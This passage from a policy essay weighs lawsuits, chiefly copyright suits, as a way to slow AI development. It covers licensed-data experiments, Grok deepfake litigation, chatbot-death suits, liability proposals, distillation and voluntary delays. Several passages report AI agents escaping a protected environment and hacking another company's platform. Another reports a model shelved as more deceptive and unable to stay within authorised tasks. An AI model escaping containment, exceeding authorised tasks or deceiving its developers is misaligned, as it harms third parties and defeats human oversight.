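Kandpal and colleagues followed a much stricter rule, using only works in the public domain or under open licences. Their dataset, the Common Pile, has eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, one with a trillion tokens and one with two trillion, and compared them with models of the same size and training budget trained on unlicensed text.

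The trillion-token model beat its rivals, including the first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was particularly good at code and academic knowledge but worse at everyday common sense, probably because blogs and hobby sites rarely carry open licences. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2.

The difficulty is the limited amount of text. To reach two trillion training tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model that beat both of their models on most tests, was trained on 36 trillion. At about four characters per token, the whole Common Pile contains roughly two trillion tokens, so a developer would have to go through it about 18 times to match Qwen3 8B's total.

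The Norwegian experiment measured what publishers' works add in a language with much less text. De la Rosa and colleagues trained one model on 40 billion words without the protected works and another on 82 billion words with them, giving both the same amount of training. On 28 Norwegian tasks, the second model did 6.73% better on average. They then gave the first model extra training on particular kinds of work:

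| Extra training text | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

These figures probably overstate the publishers' case a little, since the first model did not get the extra training before the comparison. The drop for fiction is harder to dismiss, although fiction made the model's writing more varied and the tests hardly measured storytelling.

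Newspapers mattered in the Norwegian experiment but hardly at all in Fan's, probably because English-language news appears in many places, while the library had digitised about 85% of all Norwegian newspapers ever published, and much of that exists nowhere else online. The advantage nearly disappeared when both models started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Mistral may have learned enough from its larger training set, or that set may have included some of the same works.

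A ban on unlicensed training would thus reduce general ability only slightly at small scale, but it would reduce ability more in specialist fields and smaller languages. In music, Suno's v6 ranked first in a listening test despite being trained without Universal's or Sony's recordings. Neither result establishes how well a frontier language model would perform under such a ban.

### When a restriction on one company still matters

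A restricted capability can remain available elsewhere without many people using it. CapCut reportedly has 736 million monthly users on phones, though it offered Seedance only to paying ones. Most will use whatever is in the app, and few will install an open-weight model because CapCut rejects a photograph of their grandfather. The share of use lost is roughly the leader's share of users multiplied by the fraction who don't switch. If a company serves 60% of users and a third of them move to a rival, total use falls by 40%. Udio's cancellations and Suno's new subscriptions in November 2025 would show how many people switch.

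Quality matters more to professionals than to people making jokes for friends. A film-maker who needs a character to look the same in every shot may find that only the best model is good enough, and so could have no usable tool during a month's wait for Seedance.

Some data also has no substitute. A hospital may notice a two-point difference in a model's score on a medical test, and a Norwegian newspaper archive is hard to replace. Licences can then give richer companies an advantage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked its rivals'. A start-up without such deals may build a worse product or none.

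Rights holders can also get several substitutes restricted at about the same time. Disney sent letters to Google, Character.AI and ByteDance within five months, and after each one, users had fewer services where they could get Darth Vader. This approach works best against features that only a few large companies offer.

### How long the ability was missing

The estimates below cover ordinary use, and they count a rival's product only if the public could use it at the time.

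| Medium | Main restriction | What people could use instead | Estimated delay to the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | OpenAI withdrew Sky | ChatGPT's other voices, ElevenLabs | None |
| Music | Udio ended downloads | Suno, ACE-Step | None |
| Images | Gemini refused Disney characters | Midjourney | None |
| Video | Seedance 2.0 reached other countries late | Veo, Sora | None for ordinary clips, 10 to 23 days for Seedance's quality |
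| Text | OpenAI switched off Browse with Bing | Bing Chat, Bard | None |

The figure for music could be too low. Google's public test of MusicLM in May 2023 would not generate vocals, and Suno's test version came out in July. If Google held back a good singing model purely for legal reasons, that delayed public access to one by about two months. However, MusicLM's vocals may not have been good enough for the delay to matter.

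For text, a rule that required permission for all training would have a larger effect. The Common Pile models appeared in June 2025 and roughly matched Llama 2, which Meta had released 23 months earlier, in July 2023. Much of that gap reflects an academic team's small budget, and a company with more money could close some of it by buying licences.

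## Whether the same pressure could restrain more dangerous capabilities

Rules on training data come closer to slowing AI as a whole than withdrawing any single feature does, so some people who fear an AI catastrophe have taken an interest in copyright. In online debates from 2022 onwards, they proposed paying for artists' lawsuits in the hope that a court would make AI companies license everything they train on. Models would then have less training data and improve more slowly, giving safety researchers more time.

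### The case for funding artists' lawsuits

These advocates expected lawsuits to work faster than legislation, because a new AI law might take years and companies would lobby to weaken it, whereas a company being sued can only try not to lose. One advocate cited Peter Thiel, the investor who secretly paid for the privacy suit that bankrupted the news site Gawker. Others wanted to help people harmed by chatbots to sue, so that investors would see AI as a legal risk.

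They also pointed to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. If neighbours sue because a plant will spoil their view, someone worried about the climate has good reason to help them, since a cancelled plant emits nothing no matter who got it cancelled.

If rights-holders settle and the company keeps developing its models, their lawsuits do nothing to restrain dangerous capabilities. AI companies have mostly settled in this way, as Anthropic did when it paid authors and kept every model. The lawsuits have also been slow, and no American judge has yet ordered the maker of a chatbot to stop training on unlicensed work.

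A licensing rule would probably also weaken harmless abilities more than dangerous ones. The models trained only on openly licensed text were particularly good at code, which matters far more than novels or song lyrics for cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model trained without recent fiction could still look for flaws in a bank's software.

Critics predicted that companies short of data would turn to synthetic data, which is generated by AI models. They cited AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and beat an earlier version that had studied human games. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as with games, proofs and code, so the switch would be easiest in the fields closest to cyberattacks and automated research. One critic thought the switch could make AI more dangerous, because a system that learns to pursue goals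 by trial and error seemed riskier than one that learns to predict text.

Other critics warned that a lost case could set a precedent that helps the industry. That has partly happened, since Judge Alsup ruled in a suit by authors that training on books was fair use. Some also thought it dishonest to pursue a ban on AI under another name.

The argument about investors has more support, because the lawsuit against Ross cut off the company's funding. But the companies nearest to dangerous capabilities are not short of money. Wilf-Townsend points out that the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank 25th among the world's national economies, between Sweden and Argentina.

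### Five conditions that helped rights holders

Rights holders got results most easily when five conditions held: somebody owned the voice, character or song and could sue over it; outsiders could see or hear the copy; the law set damages for each work; the defendant could pay; and the company sold the feature to the public, so it had something to withdraw. Three dangerous capabilities meet these conditions to very different degrees.

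| Condition | Help with biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plaintiff | Nobody until an attack | The organisation that was hacked | Nobody obvious |
| A visible output | Private conversations | The break-in, but not always the model behind it | Nothing, if the work stays inside the company |
| A set sum per work | No | No, victims must prove their losses | No |
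| A defendant who can pay | Not for a mass attack | Usually, if the developer is liable | Yes |
| A feature on public sale | Yes, behind filters | Partly | Often not |

Of the dangerous uses of AI, cyberattacks are the most similar to copyright infringement, because a hacked company knows it has been harmed and can sue for its losses under US computer crime law. But it may not know which model was responsible. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's online platform. They say OpenAI itself took days to find out.

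Help with biological weapons resembles a film character in one respect. A company can block it with a filter and lose few customers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already filter such requests. But a studio is fairly content if most services stop drawing Darth Vader, whereas a terrorist needs only one model that answers. Suppose ten suppliers offer equally capable models, and each independently has a 10% chance of leaving the filter out. The chance that at least one model is unfiltered is

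$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If the odds were the same and the suppliers had equal market shares, a studio would expect to get rid of about 90% of the copies.

Pressure like that from copyright lawsuits is least suited to restraining automated AI research. A laboratory can use a new model to design the next one for months without releasing it, so no customer will post evidence of what it does and no rival will notice. A court order against selling the model would not stop that work. Companies also give up a feature most readily when it earns them little, and a system that speeds up their own research may be the most valuable thing they own.

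### Sexual images made with Grok

The sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, meet almost all the conditions. In late December 2025, the company gave Grok an image editor that worked inside the social network X, and users began telling it to undress people in photographs that others had posted. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes millions of such images, some of children, and reports that the companies took weeks to get the problem under control.

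X first limited some of the image features to paying users. The company says it also tightened Grok's protections, so Grok should refuse to make any explicit image of a minor or a real person. Government pressure was probably the main cause of these changes. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, while the victims' lawsuits were only starting.

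The lawsuits have moved slowly since then. One group of women had to fight xAI to keep their names out of their case, and Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that they won. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI on 18 November 2026 over images that removed her hijab and put her in lingerie. She alleges that when she reported the images in January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). By contrast, Disney got its characters off Character.AI within about 12 days of sending a letter.

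Part of the difference is how much plaintiffs can claim. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia can claim at most $2,500 per wilful violation and Oregon $25,000, compared with $150,000 per work under copyright law. The totals could still be large, since Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement separately. Virginia says people could still make abusive images after X put the features behind a paywall, and that its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before it sued.

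SpaceX blames users who deliberately bypassed its safeguards. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, that it has sued one of them. Midjourney also says its users make the pictures, but a studio suing Midjourney can point to a character that the system drew without being tricked.

Legislators have set firmer rules. Since May 2026, a federal law has required platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. On 1 August, Minnesota banned apps and websites that make such images, with fines of $500,000, and xAI failed to block the ban, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Lawsuits have worked better against small "nudify" sites, which do little besides make these images. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 in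 August 2024, and within a year about ten had shut down or blocked Californians. Small defendants also disappeared in the Ross and Lovo cases.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. The company immediately announced new safety measures, including a notice that pointed users to a helpline. A year later it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

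On 26 August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. Within a week, OpenAI promised parental controls, and it released them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. That is about as fast as companies have acted on complaints about characters and voices. Like those complaints, the families' complaints concerned something outsiders could recognise, because the families had the conversations on their children's phones.

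The companies also faced pressure from government. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, began an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots that October. Character.AI's ban followed both. OpenAI's parental controls are easier to credit to the Raines' lawsuit, since OpenAI promised them before either step.

The controls did not end the litigation. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a later suit by the mother of another user. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' claims resemble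 those they had recently settled with Meta over social media.

These grieving families had a reason to sue and a legal claim only after someone had died. When a chatbot harms one person at a time, a lawsuit over the first death can protect later users. But a biological attack might kill thousands of people before anyone had grounds to sue.

### Asking a judge to stop the laboratories

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt work on more capable AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit before a disaster occurs. They also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Unlike the copyright suits, this one directly targets automated AI research.

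The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful business practices, and they also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and deploying systems that hack other people's computers.

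The nonprofits face at least three legal difficulties. First, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits may be able to point to the staff time they have spent on AI, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Second, an "unlawful" practice generally has to break some other law. Hacking does that, but no statute clearly forbids building a smarter model. Third, private plaintiffs can win court orders and refunds but not damages, so the companies do not face the kind of liability that made Anthropic settle. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Wilf-Townsend expects judges to avoid rulings that would badly harm the industry, and this order would harm it far more than a loss on fair use.

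Florida may have achieved more. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, asking the court to end what the complaint calls a dangerous public nuisance. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that request and would not resume until it had added safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report.

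If Florida's lawsuit caused OpenAI to pause training, it restrained AI training more than any copyright suit has. But on 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. An escape is a good reason to stop training even without a lawsuit. The judge has not ruled on Florida's request, so the pause remains OpenAI's decision. An attorney general, unlike a novelist, can also act for the public without first suffering a loss.

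### Liability for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 to change tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, so that it would deter catastrophes. The usual threat of damages fails in the worst cases because a company that caused a million deaths could not pay for them and might not exist afterwards. Weil would let courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, whenever a smaller accident suggests that the company had also risked a disaster too large to compensate.

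In simplified form, the extra sum is

$$P = \frac{q \times C}{w}$$

where *C* is the cost of the catastrophe, *q* its probability and *w* the probability of the smaller accident. In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the chance of a lesser accident is 5%, a company that has one would owe $20 billion, and on average it would pay for the whole risk. Weil would also hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as the law does with people who use explosives, and might require them to carry insurance.

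This would fix two of the weaknesses of copyright suits. The victim of a small accident could sue over the risk of a large one, and the sum at stake could be enormous. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. If the accident in the example had caused $50 million of harm, the $20 billion would be 400 times that. Legislators could change the rules of negligence but not this limit, because it comes from the Constitution.

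The nonprofits quote a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That supports Weil's premise that some AI risks are uninsurable, but it also makes compulsory insurance seem less practical.

Critics such as Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, object that juries are unpredictable and that lawsuits are a poor way to write technical standards. In 2025 Ball proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Weil could answer that a company knows its own risks better than a certifier does, and will look for them if it has to pay damages. However, a jury would need an estimate of *q*, and experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a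 factor of ten. Weil's proposal also applies only after an accident that people find out about, so automated research inside a laboratory could again escape liability.

### The argument about China, and the copying of models

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argued in an essay early in the litigation that China would benefit if AI developers lost on fair use. It pointed out that Chinese developers worry less about access to data, and that countries such as Japan and Israel have more permissive rules on text and data mining. It calculated that *The New York Times* could claim more than $2.4 trillion from OpenAI and Microsoft.

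That figure was always a maximum. For the roughly six million articles the newspaper now lists, the maximum is about $905 billion, and Anthropic settled for a small fraction of its own. The evidence on permitted data also suggests that strict rules would reduce models' general ability only a little, at least in English. Chinese companies that want American customers can face the same claims, as ByteDance and MiniMax have. The think tank's point about location is stronger. If training were unlawful only in the United States, companies could train their models abroad. Getty's claim about training failed in Britain because Stability AI had trained its model elsewhere.

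The argument is stronger against limits on dangerous capabilities, because those are the ones a government fears a rival having. If an American court ordered the five largest developers to stop, no Chinese laboratory would have to.

The US government has sided with the developers on copyright. President Trump said in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learn from, and the Justice Department has backed OpenAI against the *Times*. Trump has also rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy". In Britain, ministers proposed a copyright exception for AI training in December 2024, which rights holders could opt out of, but musicians, writers and the House of Lords opposed it. Parliament left the exception out of the data law it passed in June 2025, and ministers have since backed away from the proposal, so commercial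 training in Britain still generally needs permission.

American AI laboratories also complain of being copied. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs much less than training from scratch. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such operation against it so far, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Gizmodo reports that this operation involved nearly 25,000 accounts and tens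 of millions of exchanges. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside Anthropic's own settlement with authors for downloading their books.

No laboratory appears to have sued over distillation. The companies have written to officials, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they share information to detect it. The venture capital firm Variant explains in *License to Distill* that Anthropic's legal claims over training on its outputs are relatively weak, so any case would focus on how the copier got access. A model's answers may lack the human author that copyright requires, so the main claim left would be breach of the terms of service, against a defendant in China.

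So three of the world's richest technology companies have turned to the government and to one another instead of the courts, even though one of them had counted the fraudulent accounts. An artist's chances against the same defendants look poor. Distillation also slightly weakens the argument about China, because a developer that learns from American models will learn less when those models are released late.

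### Delays that companies chose

Laboratories have also delayed models over their own safety concerns. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after testing its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited a few weeks for a replacement.

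On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors can carry on training.

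The estimate depends on the accuracy of the group's model, but it is a useful guide to what a copyright injunction might do. If a judge stopped one leading laboratory from training, and the effect grew in proportion to the length of the ban, postponing dangerous capabilities by a month would take a ban of about 500 days. A much longer ban might be more effective than this proportion implies if the company permanently lost its lead, or less effective if its researchers left for rivals.

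Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The nonprofits had sued 18 days earlier, but the suit is unlikely to be the main cause, because Amodei had called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. Six days after that call, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver, but Altman thought the companies could begin without one.

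A slowdown at several laboratories would postpone dangerous capabilities far more than Anthropic's slowdown can alone. But antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so arranging a joint slowdown is legally risky. Even if the subscribers lose their case, companies now have a reason to delay separately.

### What lawsuits discourage

Legal pressure can make AI companies more secretive. In 2020 OpenAI listed the main text collections used to train GPT-3, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, citing competition and safety. Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the sources for its first Llama model. In July 2023, the same month that authors sued it, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only in general terms. Competition could explain much of this, but disclosing the use of pirated books clearly helps plaintiffs. Outside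 researchers need details of the training data to check whether it included a test's answers or papers on dangerous viruses.

The nonprofits' suit could also discourage executives from speaking candidly about danger. The nonprofits build much of their case on the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If such remarks help to win an injunction, company lawyers will advise executives to stop making them, and the public will hear less from the people who know the systems best.

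The Electronic Frontier Foundation worries that wins or settlements for rights holders would leave AI to wealthy companies. That would hurt academic researchers, including those who study safety. But it might make AI easier to govern, since regulators can watch five developers more closely than fifty, although the five would have more money for lobbying.

Lawsuits also uncover information, as when the record companies got access to Suno's training data. But lawyers usually see such material under a confidentiality order, so they can't share it with safety researchers.
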